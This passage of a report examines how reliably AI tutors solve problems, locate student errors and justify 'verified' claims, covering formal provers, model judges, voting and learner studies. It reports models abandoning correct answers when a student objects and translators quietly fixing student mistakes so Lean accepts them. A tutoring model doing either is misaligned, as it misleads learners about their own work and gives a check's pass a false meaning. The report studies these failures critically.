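so nearly one solution in five contains an error. With twenty steps the figure falls to 67%. For nine out of ten ten-step solutions to be entirely right, each step has to be right about 99% of the time. The same arithmetic makes the result of Gupta and colleagues less surprising. If their dialogues had contained ten tutor replies each, 56.6% would correspond to replies that were individually right about 94.5% of the time.

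Errors in different steps are probably not independent. Later steps use earlier results, so a tutor that misreads the price will get every later amount that depends on it wrong. Once a model has written a false step, it is also more likely to write further steps that agree with it. But a model trained to recognise its mistakes may catch an error before it affects later steps.

Some steps are also harder than others. Tithi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints*, ran a logic checker on every step of proofs written by four models. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy ranged from 99% for steps that swapped the two halves of an "or" statement to 64% for steps that turned "if p then q" into "if not q then not p". The wrong steps also drew on longer statements than the right ones. Average accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular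 step is correct.

If errors in different steps are not independent, and each of ten steps is right in 98% of solutions, all ten could be right in anywhere from 80% to 98% of solutions. The figure is 80% if no solution contains more than one error, because each step is then wrong in a different 2% of solutions, and 98% if the errors always occur together. The 82% from the simple calculation is close to the worst case.

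A tutor's average accuracy can mislead a learner when its errors cluster in hard problems. Suppose a tutor makes no mistakes on nine problems out of ten, but gets each step right only 80% of the time on the tenth. It still gets 98% of steps right on average, and about 91% of its ten-step solutions are entirely right. But only 11% of its solutions to the hard problems are entirely right, and a pupil working on one can't tell that from the average.

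### Solving is rarely the obstacle now

Current models rarely fail on school problems. *SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even Qwen3-8B solves 92.1% of the problems in MathTutorBench, a set of tests for mathematics tutors. The leading models do about as well on university problems with diagrams. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars found in bridges and roofs. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0% of them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that free ChatGPT users get, came last with 64.5%, so the choice of model still matters at this level.

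Finding a student's mistake is a different skill. Training a model to teach can evidently make it better at encouraging and guiding students but worse at finding their mistakes. On MathTutorBench, Qwen3-8B scored only 37.1% on locating mistakes. One earlier training method raised its average teaching score from 52.5% to 63.2% but cut its score for locating mistakes to 18.7%. The method that Xu and colleagues propose reached 79.2% for teaching and 30.3% for locating mistakes, still below the original 37.1%.

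Larger commercial models do better. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) compared how four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.5 Instant) replied to students who had made mistakes. The models identified that there was a mistake in 91.5% to 100% of replies, but located it in only 72.5% to 78% and made clear what the student should do next in 46.5% to 63.5%. An automatic evaluator gave these scores, so its errors affect them.

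In *TrussTutor-Bench*, by contrast, each of the 13 models found the faulty step in at least 90.4% of flawed solutions. These solutions were typed, with numbered steps and a single error. The error was in step 1 for one type of mistake and almost always in step 2 for the other. Apostolakis and colleagues accept that a model could therefore partly guess the location, and they treat the scores as an upper bound for real student work, which is often handwritten.

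Their most revealing test used correct solutions. The simulated student insisted that the work was wrong, because her friends, her professor and the answer key all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. A complete solution is a derivation, so a model could check it without regard to what the professor thinks. Some models did this far more reliably than others:

| Model | Solved the problem itself | Confirmed correct work despite the student's objection |
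|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5% | 76.0% |

Even on problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected correct work at rates from 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50.0% (GLM-5.3-Flash). Apostolakis and colleagues didn't ask about the same solutions in neutral words, so some of these rejections may come from a general tendency to find fault rather than from the wording. They also ran each model only once per problem. Still, if a pupil correctly works out £80 and then doubts herself, a tutor that can solve the problem could talk her out of her answer.

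### Work without a single right answer

Working out why a student went wrong is harder than finding the faulty line. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) took 100 moments from real tutoring sessions in which a student had given a wrong or incomplete response. Two researchers sorted them into five kinds of difficulty, including a conceptual gap, a slip in carrying out the right method and the wrong choice of operation, and used a sixth label when there was too little evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 then did the same task.

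The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two researchers reached only 0.59 before they discussed the 29 cases on which they differed. The models agreed with the researchers' final labels at a similar level, 0.52 to 0.60. They agreed more with one another, at 0.76 to 0.78, because they made many of the same mistakes. A majority vote among the models matched the human labels no better than the best single model did.

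When the models were wrong, they most often diagnosed a conceptual gap. In one case, the recording cut off while a pupil was in the middle of a division. The researchers decided that nobody could tell what had gone wrong, but all three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. Overall, the researchers withheld a diagnosis in 21% of cases and the models in only 9% to 10%. Cohn and colleagues had deliberately chosen many cases that were hard to classify, so agreement might be higher in ordinary sessions. The pupil who answers £75 is also hard to diagnose, because the number alone doesn't show whether she misunderstands percentages or misread the question.

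A detailed marking scheme makes judgement easier by breaking it into smaller checks. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash marked 89% to over 99% of the items in such schemes correctly, depending on the course. The scheme for one question accepted two correct answers with opposite signs, but GPT-5.1 sometimes failed to recognise the second. An essay question has far more than two good answers. Cohn and colleagues cite a 2025 study of literacy assessment by Henkel, Vanacore and Roberts, in which models remained consistent even as their agreement with human markers declined. Getting the same comment on an essay twice therefore doesn't confirm that the comment is right.

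The course recommendation needs a prediction of how the student would do in each course, as well as a diagnosis. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) tested a much easier prediction in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*. They gave GPT-4.1 the records of students working through chemistry problems and asked how likely each student was to get the next step right. The students got about 36% of the steps right. The model's average estimate was 69% when it was given only the student's last remark, and 83% when it was also given the problem, earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

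The model was also barely better than chance at telling which steps would succeed. With the fuller record, it would rate a successful step above an unsuccessful one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The data come from only ten students, and GPT-4.1 is well behind current models. But the model only had to predict the next step, while a course recommendation involves predicting how a student will do over months. The biases in these two studies would also tend to push the recommendation in opposite directions, toward the lower course if a tool mistakes slips for conceptual gaps and toward the higher one if it overestimates students.

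## What an automatic check of the steps guarantees

A tutor's maker can automatically check a solution before the pupil sees it, or the pupil's own steps before the tutor comments on them. These checks vary widely in strength. A proof assistant can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, while a vote among several samples from one model shows only that the model tends to give the same answer. Checks also often test something other than the text on the pupil's screen, such as a formal statement, a number or a program.

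### Proof assistants and the translation gap

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, the user supplies a statement and a proof, and a core program called the kernel confirms that every step follows by fixed rules from the assumptions and from earlier results. With p for the jacket's original price in pounds, the statement could be

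0.75 × p = 60 ⊢ p = 80,

where ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left. If the kernel accepts a proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it.

But Lean starts from the equation, not from the shop. A person or a model first has to turn "£60 after a 25% discount" into 0.75 × p = 60. Suppose a model writes p = 60 + 0.25 × 60 instead. Lean will then accept a proof that p = 75, because 75 does follow from that assumption. This is the translation gap: a prover certifies the formal statement, not the sentence that the learner reads. (Researchers call a translation "faithful" if it keeps the original meaning, which is not the sense the word has for explanations.)

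A small slip in translating a theorem into Lean can make it false or trivial. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives two faulty versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as a stretch of the number line that includes its endpoints) attains its maximum. One leaves out the condition that the set contains at least one point, which makes the statement false. The other swaps the order of "there is" and "for every", so it claims only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, because the same point can be chosen. A proof of that version would pass the check without showing that the function attains a maximum.

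### LeanTutor

Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *LeanTutor*, describe a prototype that lets students write proofs in ordinary English and keeps Lean out of sight. It works in three stages:

1. A language model translates the student's proof into Lean one step at a time, and Lean compiles each step together with the earlier ones. If Lean reports only that part of the proof is still missing, the system accepts the step and goes on. After any other error message, it treats the student's step as wrong and stops.
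2. If the proof is wrong or unfinished, a model proposes 12 possible next steps. The system discards those that Lean rejects, those that use forbidden theorems and those that lead back to an earlier position. It then searches up to eight steps deep for a complete proof.
3. A model turns the translated proof, Lean's error message and the next step into feedback, which consists of a description of the error, a hint or question, and an explicit next step.

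Lean's guarantee covers only the steps written in Lean. Language models translate the text into Lean and translate the result back, and Lean does not check the sentence that the student reads.

To test the system, Patel and colleagues built a set of 371 proofs of basic facts about whole numbers, such as a + b = b + a. They wrote all the English themselves, and made 146 incorrect proofs by deleting a step near the end. The model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Given a reference proof by the course staff, it translated 56.8% of individual steps correctly, but only 18.0% of correct proofs from beginning to end. For 30.1% of the incorrect proofs, it translated everything before the error correctly and Lean then rejected the faulty step. Without the reference proof, the three figures fell to 32.9%, 6.7% and 14.4%.

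The model relied heavily on the reference proof. In 89% of its correct translations, the right Lean command appeared in that proof, and in 51% of its incorrect translations, it had copied a command from the proof. When the reference proof didn't contain the right command, the model found it only 32% of the time. A student who takes a different route from her teacher is therefore more likely to have her work mistranslated, and the system will usually treat the resulting error message as her mistake.

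Patel and colleagues also had the model translate whole proofs at once. Lean accepted 50 of the 150 results as complete proofs, but only 40 results matched the intended translation, so Lean accepted at least ten that did not match. The matching test is strict and may have rejected some legitimate alternatives.

Two graduate students then rated the feedback from 1 to 5. LeanTutor's hints scored 3.7 for accuracy, compared with 3.1 for the same model without Lean, and its next steps scored 3.7 compared with 2.8. Both scored 3.4 for identifying the error. The ratings cover 21 incorrect proofs, which the team picked from the 44 that the system had translated successfully. They therefore measure what Lean adds only when the translation works, which it did for fewer than a third of the incorrect proofs.

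### When the translator repairs the mistake

The same Berkeley group later tried a successor in a linear algebra course. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) collected 137 proofs from 23 study sessions, and experts compared each step with its Lean translation. The system mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, the translator fixed a student's small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns), because Lean wouldn't compile the statement otherwise. The system could then mark the student's line as correct after checking only the corrected version.

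LeanSide also reported an error in 11 of 56 fully correct proofs and called another 4 incomplete. A proof assistant can't refute a true statement, but the software that searches for a proof may fail to find one, and LeanSide shows the student that failure as an error message. Acceptance is therefore much stronger evidence than rejection. Even when a rejection was right, only 61 of 97 messages about individual steps explained what was wrong with the step.

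Some steps passed for reasons the student hadn't intended. One student opened the Lean code and found that a verified step was true only because both sides came to 0. In another case, the system had used the final conclusion to prove a step on the way to it. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) treats following the written argument as a separate requirement for a formal proof, in addition to reaching the same conclusion. LeanTutor and LeanSide partly address this requirement by translating step by step, but Lean itself doesn't enforce it.

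*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often translators repair mistakes. The researchers had a model alter 12,784 steps from correct solutions to make each one false, then translated the altered steps into Lean and ran an automatic prover on the results. If the prover succeeds, the translator must have changed the claim, since a false statement has no proof. Three model judges agreed that the alteration had worked in 97.8% of cases, so very few of the prover's successes can have come from steps that were still true.

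In one example, the original step assumed that 3ˣ = 5 and derived the value 45. The altered version replaced 45 with 51. The translator Kimina treated x as a real number in the original but as a whole number in the altered version. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

The four systems trained specially for translation often corrected errors in this way. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, also did it most on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training these systems to produce provable Lean teaches them to repair whatever they receive. The general-purpose models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus did it less. A tutor's maker should probably prefer one of those, since the check matters most when a step is wrong.

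The gap affects professional mathematics too. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the result may well be right, but a mathematician who reads the paper is following an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

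The usual safeguard is to have a person read the formal statement. After reports that an AI system had solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied in Nguyễn's thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that someone first had to confirm "that we've got the statement correct". The research organisation Epoch AI had an expert review every machine-translated statement in its set of Erdős problems. A tutor's maker could do the same once for each stored exercise, but nobody can review a step that a pupil has just typed.

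### Substitution and computer algebra

Substitution takes an equation and a proposed answer, and checks whether the answer satisfies the equation. For the jacket, £80 passes and £75 fails, because 75 × 0.75 is 56.25, not 60. A computer algebra system, which manipulates equations by exact rules instead of predicting text, can do the same for equations too complicated to check by hand.

The check can still miss a mistake in translating the problem into an equation, because somebody has to supply that equation. If a tutor misreads £60 as £66, its answer of £88 would still pass. A pass also doesn't show that the answer is complete. For example, x = 3 satisfies x² = 9, but so does x = −3.

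Substituting the answer back into the problem doesn't test the steps either. A tutor could write "The discount was £20, so the original price was 60 + 20 = £80." The answer passes the check, and both statements are true. But nobody could know the discount was £20 without already knowing the original price, so the explanation doesn't teach the pupil how to solve the next problem.

Computer algebra can also compare one line of working with the next. For example, it can confirm that 0.75 × p = 60 and p = 60 / 0.75 have the same solution. The right check depends on whether the writer claims that the second line follows from the first or that the two are equivalent, because x² = 9 follows from x = 3 but isn't equivalent to it. The check also doesn't cover the sentences between the equations, such as a tutor's explanation of why it divided.

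For that reason, some researchers combine computer algebra with a language model. *LinAlg-Bench* (2026), a test of linear algebra, uses SymPy to certify the correct answers and Gemini 3.0 Pro to trace each failed solution to its first wrong value. A simple rule then classifies an arithmetic error as a sign error if the wrong value has the same absolute value as the right one. SymPy can prove that the final answer is wrong, but the diagnosis still comes from a language model.

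### Running code against tests

The maker of a programming tutor can check the code the tutor writes by running it on a set of inputs and comparing the results with the expected outputs. A pass means that the program gave the expected output for each of those inputs.

Suppose a tutor writes a program to work out an original price from any sale price and discount, but the program always divides by 0.75. It passes a test with £60 and 25% because it returns the correct answer, £80. With £60 and 50%, it also returns £80, when it should return £120. More tests catch more errors, but they can't cover every input. The expected outputs can also be wrong. A model that mistakenly adds 25% of the sale price back could write both a faulty program and a test that expects £75.

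Tests don't check the tutor's explanation of the code. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate check for explanations. The claims in the explanation must be true of the code, and they must be enough to establish the conclusion. A model extracts the claims and writes them as formal facts, and a logic program tests whether the conclusion follows. The check validated the model's reasoning about 13 of 20 errors involving variables that had no value yet. In 20 comparisons of two programs, it caught 6 of the model's 8 wrong judgements.

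Sistla and colleagues tested only the second condition and left the first to future work. An explanation can therefore pass the check with a false claim about the code, as long as the claim supports the conclusion. In one of their examples, Gemini's explanations in several runs included the claim that reading a character was safe because the program first checked its position in the text. The program actually read the character before checking its position.

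### A second language model as judge

A model judge receives the problem and the worked steps, sometimes with a reference solution, and predicts whether each step is right. It can check steps in ordinary language without a formal translation, so makers can use it where none of the earlier checks apply. But a pass means only that another model didn't report a fault, so it doesn't make the steps verifiable.

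For *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), Daheim, Macina and colleagues collected 1,002 solutions to school word problems and had teachers mark the first wrong step. GPT-3.5 generated the incorrect solutions, so they may differ from real pupils' work. When GPT-3.5 judged whether whole solutions were right, it scored 0.59 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed errors with false alarms. With a reference solution, its score rose to 0.97, probably because it could compare the final answers. Locating the first wrong step was harder. The best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.56 without a reference solution and 0.70 with one.

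Even an imperfect judge improved the tutor's replies. Teachers rated 37.5% of GPT-3.5's replies as factually correct when it answered the student directly, and 62.5% when the system first wrote a description of the error. The comparison covers only 40 conversations, and the teachers often disagreed. They also rated just 45% of human tutors' replies as correct, so the ratings are better evidence that the replies improved than of how good they were.

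All those models are now old. A more recent paper, *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026), reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5 found the first wrong step in only 4.7% to 10.0% of flawed solutions. These figures may be too low, because the human labels count steps from zero and a model that counts from one would get nearly every location wrong. In one of the examples, GPT-4 described the same mistake as the human expert but called it step 3 instead of step 2.

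Zhang and colleagues also found that judges did much better on problems they could solve themselves. GPT-5 judged 70.5% of solutions correctly on the harder set when it had solved the problem, and 24.6% when it hadn't. Part of this difference may be because easier problems have more error-free solutions, which both models recognised well.

*LiveK12Bench* (2026) compared model judges with human experts at finding errors in worked solutions to school exam questions. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for a panel of several models, close to the 0.92 between the two experts. Agreement about where a solution goes wrong can therefore be much higher than the agreement Cohn and colleagues found about why a pupil went wrong. In *Cliff* (2026), which uses a judge to help train other models, the judge rarely rejected correct solutions but missed errors in about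 10% of cases.

A judge with roughly that record could still be very useful. Suppose 500 of a tutor's 10,000 solutions are wrong, and the judge misses 10% of the wrong ones and rejects 1% of the right ones. It passes 50 wrong solutions and 9,405 right ones, so the share of wrong solutions that reach pupils falls from 5% to about 0.5%. If the judge has many of the tutor's weaknesses and misses half the wrong solutions, the share is about 2.6%. A maker can't tell which case applies without having people or some stronger test check a sample.

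### Majority voting

Majority voting asks one model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. It needs no equation, reference solution or second model. If each of five samples is wrong 20% of the time, and the samples are independent, the probability that at least three are wrong is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

A wrong majority therefore occurs at most about 5.8% of the time. The true figure may be lower, because three wrong samples form a majority only if they give the same wrong answer.

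Samples from one model are rarely independent, though. If they all share one misconception, they are either all correct or all wrong, and the error rate stays at 20%. A tutor whose prompt contains the wrong stored answer of £75 could give £75 in all five samples. The same could happen when a pupil writes "I think it's £75", since that remark is in the prompt for every sample.

Voting can make answers less accurate. If each of five independent samples has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer to a hard problem, the majority is wrong about 68% of the time. Voting helped in Pardos and Bhandari's study, probably because ChatGPT's algebra errors varied between attempts. It did not help in Cohn and colleagues' study, where the three models shared many mistakes.

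The vote also doesn't check the working. Five samples can reach £80 by different routes, one of them faulty, and the tutor may display the faulty one. To vote on the steps, a maker first has to match them across solutions, which usually means asking a model to decide which steps are equivalent.

### Tutors built from rules

Before language models, developers built tutors from hand-written rules. John Anderson and colleagues published their tutor for the programming language LISP in 1985. Daheim and colleagues describe how it used a large set of rules to check students' programs. Kenneth Koedinger worked on tutors for school algebra, and Kurt VanLehn worked on a physics tutor called Andes.

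In such a tutor, one rule might be that the original price is the sale price divided by 1 minus the discount. Another might describe a common mistake, multiplying the sale price by 1 plus the discount. If a pupil enters £75, her answer matches the second rule, and the tutor shows the message that the rule's author wrote for it: "You added 25% of the sale price, but the discount was 25% of the original price." If she asks for a hint instead, the tutor takes it from the first rule.

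The same rules check the step and supply the hint, so the explanation is guaranteed to describe how the verdict was reached. A language model's explanation of its own verdict has no such guarantee, and neither does LeanTutor's feedback, because a language model writes it in the final stage.

Patel and colleagues call these older systems "definitively correct", which goes too far. They are correct only if their authors wrote correct rules.

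Building a tutor this reliable takes a lot of labour. Daheim and colleagues note that CTAT, a toolkit for building such tutors that Koedinger helped to develop, requires authors either to list all possible solutions or to write complex rules. Four steps that a pupil may do in any order give 24 sequences to list, and six give 720, unless the author can mark the steps as interchangeable. The author also has to foresee unusual methods, or the tutor will reject them. Patel and colleagues say this labour is one reason few mathematics courses use proof tutors, although automatic graders for programming are common.

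Rules work best in subjects where experts can say in advance what counts as a correct step, such as algebra, formal logic and programming exercises. They cannot be used to judge whether a paragraph supports an essay's argument, or to interpret an explanation in a pupil's own words. Some proof tutors avoid having to interpret free wording by accepting only a restricted form of English.

Suppose a developer writes a rule that recommends the lower course to every student with three or more fraction errors. "Because of errors with fractions" is then the true reason for the recommendation, and a student who retakes the test without errors can be sure that the advice will change. But the rule does not show that students with three errors do better in the lower course.

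### Wording for a product page

Readers who see "verified answers" on a page have to guess which check the maker ran. The wordings below state what passed and what remains untested. The figures in square brackets should come from the maker's own tests on the kinds of problem its pupils bring.

| Check | Wording it would justify |
|---|---|
| Proof assistant, machine translation | "Lean accepted a proof of a formal version of this solution. An AI model wrote that version, and it may not match the text you see." |
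| Proof assistant, reviewed statement | "Lean accepted a proof of this result, and an expert confirmed that the formal statement matches the question. The explanation may follow a different route from the proof." |
| Substitution | "This answer fits the equation shown. We have not checked that the equation fits the question, or that the steps are right." |
| Computer algebra, line by line | "Each equation has the same solutions as the one before it. We have not checked the first equation against the question, or the words in between." |
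| Code tests | "This program gave the expected output for [12] test inputs. It may fail on others, and we have not tested the explanation." |
| Model judge | "A second AI model found no mistake in these steps. In our tests it missed [10%] of wrong solutions." |
| Majority vote | "Our model gave this answer in [4 of 5] attempts. The attempts can share a mistake, and we have not checked the steps." |
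| Authored rules | "This hint comes from the rule that judged your step. Our authors wrote the rules for these exercises, and may not have foreseen your method." |

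## Whether learners can check an explanation

No check in the previous section catches every mistake, so some wrong explanations will reach learners, who then have to notice the errors themselves. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps her verify the answer. They are writing about advice in general, where a program recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. Their measure of success is complementary performance, which means that the person and the program together do better than either would alone. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

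1. To do better than the program, a person has to reject some of its wrong answers while keeping most of its right ones.
2. An explanation can help her do this only if it helps her tell whether the answer in front of her is right.
3. Most explanations describe how the program reached its answer, for example by listing the facts that counted most. A wrong answer can come with a plausible description of this kind, and a right answer with a poor one.
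4. So most explanations don't help, and the exceptions are those that make the answer itself easier to verify.

Fok and Weld illustrate this with a maze. If a program reports only that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the program. If the program draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. But a faulty path doesn't prove that the maze has no way through. And if she wants to know which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect one path to be little help, because she would also need the shortest paths to the other two.

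The jacket problem is like the simple maze because checking the answer, by taking a quarter off £80, is quicker than finding it. The course recommendation is more like the question about three exits. "Because of errors with fractions" gives a reason to take one course but doesn't show that it is better than the other.

A little arithmetic shows what verification is worth. Suppose a tutor is right with probability a, and a pupil who spots every wrong answer can solve a share h of those problems herself. Together they are right with probability

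a + (1 − a) × h.

If a tutor is right 90% of the time and a pupil can solve half of the problems it gets wrong, together they can get 95% right, provided she can tell when the tutor is wrong. If she can't, copying the tutor gets her only 90%.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 comparisons from earlier research. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five people and program together did better than either alone, which is called complementary performance. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification and there was no complementary performance. The other three did show complementary performance, but so did the same people and program when the program gave only its answer and a confidence score. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

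They also think faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision, but accept that over many decisions, faithful explanations may help people learn what a system is good at. This could benefit a pupil who uses the same tutor all year.

### The knowledge a check requires

A person can verify an answer only if she knows enough about the task to recognise a solution. Almost everyone knows, for example, that a path through a maze can't cross a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to research on how groups solve problems. For a group to adopt the right answer, the members who couldn't find it must know enough to recognise it when someone explains it.

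Learners often fail to meet this condition, because they turn to a tutor for the knowledge they would need to check its explanations. A pupil who believes that adding 25% undoes a 25% discount will find the £75 solution convincing, since it contains the mistake she would have made. She may still be able to check the answer by taking a quarter off £75, if she thinks to do so.

The thesis is about making good decisions, not about learning. A correct explanation can teach a pupil something even if she can't verify it. But if Fok and Weld are right, explanations will do little to protect learners from a tutor's mistakes, especially those with the least knowledge.

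### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make some errors, to test whether learners would notice them. According to Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), 177 college students and adult learners used it as they wished while working through practice problems. They also had an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

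On average, participants had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, although the bonus gave them a reason to report it. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap of at least 30 percentage points is hard to explain that way. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors reduced participants' confidence in their own ability.

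Some participants checked a chatbot's reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may see no conflict, or may see one because her own belief is wrong. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. People who trusted it less reported its errors more often.

People who had used chatbots less and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report the errors. The errors also lowered practice scores more among women and among those who knew less statistics beforehand. Li suggests that teachers could wait to introduce a chatbot until students have learned the basics. This would make errors easier to catch, but students would have to learn the basics without the chatbot.

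### When all the feedback was wrong

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result. The study randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who worked on twelve mathematics problems. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, the second received feedback with errors in half of the messages, the third received feedback with errors in every message, and the fourth received none. Everyone answered the same questions before and after each lesson.

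Learners improved significantly whether the feedback was always accurate or always wrong, and both groups gained significantly more than the group without feedback. The learners whose feedback was always wrong were also more confused and spent longer on the task. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback, but the study found no sign that prior knowledge changed how the feedback affected learning. If noticing the errors produced the gain, learners who noticed more of them would probably have gained more.

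Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results. Learners soon stop trusting a tutor that is wrong every time, but the statistics learners had a chatbot that was often right. The group most like them had errors in half of its feedback, and its improvement was not statistically significant. This doesn't prove that half-wrong feedback is worse than entirely wrong feedback, since the difference could be due to chance. Steinbach and colleagues' learners also received feedback on problems they were working on, so they could compare it with their own attempts, while Li and colleagues' participants could ask the chatbot to explain an idea they had not yet understood.

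The two studies also measured different things. The statistics scores come from practice problems that participants did while they had access to the chatbot, so some participants may simply have used its wrong information in their answers. Steinbach and colleagues compared tests taken before and after the lessons.

Pupils can learn from mistakes when they know they are mistakes. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites research in which finding and correcting faulty solutions led to a deeper understanding than studying correct ones alone. A tutor's maker could show pupils the £75 solution and ask what is wrong with it. The statistics learners had no such prompt and missed most of the errors.

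### Disclaimers and warnings

Many chatbots display a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". In spring 2024, Bo, Kumar and colleagues ran an early classroom test of such messages in a database course at a Canadian university (*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, 2024). The 199 students who completed the assignment answered a hard question alone, then revised their answers with help from a tutor running on GPT-4. For some students, every tutor reply ended with a reminder to double-check it.

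The tutor often gave poor advice on this question, although the researchers had not planned for it to do so. Students lost an average of 0.10 of a possible 1.0 marks after using it, while their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Those who saw the disclaimer lost an average of 0.05 marks, and the others lost 0.14. If the disclaimer had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence that it helped is suggestive at best.

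A smaller loss also doesn't show that students were checking the advice. They may have followed it less, which helps when the advice is bad but lowers their marks when it is good. However, the students who saw the disclaimer wrote longer messages, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which may mean they gave more of their own reasoning.

Bo and colleagues also showed some students the tutor's system prompt. Seeing it did not protect their scores, although their confidence rose less than that of students who saw neither the prompt nor a summary of its goals. Many students disliked having to verify the replies. They wanted guaranteed accuracy or references to course material, and one wanted assurance that the tutor, not the student, would be responsible for any mistakes.

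Nagashima and colleagues tested a warning on younger learners, 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised systems of equations with a fox character called Maddox, whose hints came from hand-written rules. Some pupils saw a message three times saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others were told only to read his messages carefully.

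The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups made about as many errors and did not differ significantly in the time they took. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warning may have made pupils question the hints and ask for more to clarify them, or made pupils less sure of their own work. It could also have led some to rely on hints instead of thinking. The study shows that a warning changes what pupils do, but it could not test whether a warning helps them find errors, because Maddox never made any. Class cancellations also kept many pupils from taking the final test, so the paper reports no results on learning.

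### Shorter replies and constant doubt

In a follow-up study of science and mathematics learners, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) changed how the chatbot wrote. Shorter replies helped learners detect logical errors, perhaps because incompatible claims are easier to spot when less text separates them. But shorter replies did not lead learners to consult other resources more often, so they would do little to help learners catch a false claim that is consistent with the rest of the reply.

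A chatbot that expressed uncertainty in every reply made people less likely to adopt its wrong answers, but had mixed effects on learning. The same warning on every reply can't help people decide which ones to check, because it appears with right answers as well as wrong ones. If a tutor wrote "I may be wrong about this" after both £75 and £80, a pupil could reasonably ignore the phrase or stop using the tutor. Li and colleagues conclude that signals of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need support to stay engaged when they turn away from the chatbot.

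### Sources and visible contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They gave 308 US adults eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from an invented model called Theta, which was right half the time. Participants could open any links in the reply but could not search the web themselves.

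| Theta's reply contained | Participants right when Theta was right | Participants right when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

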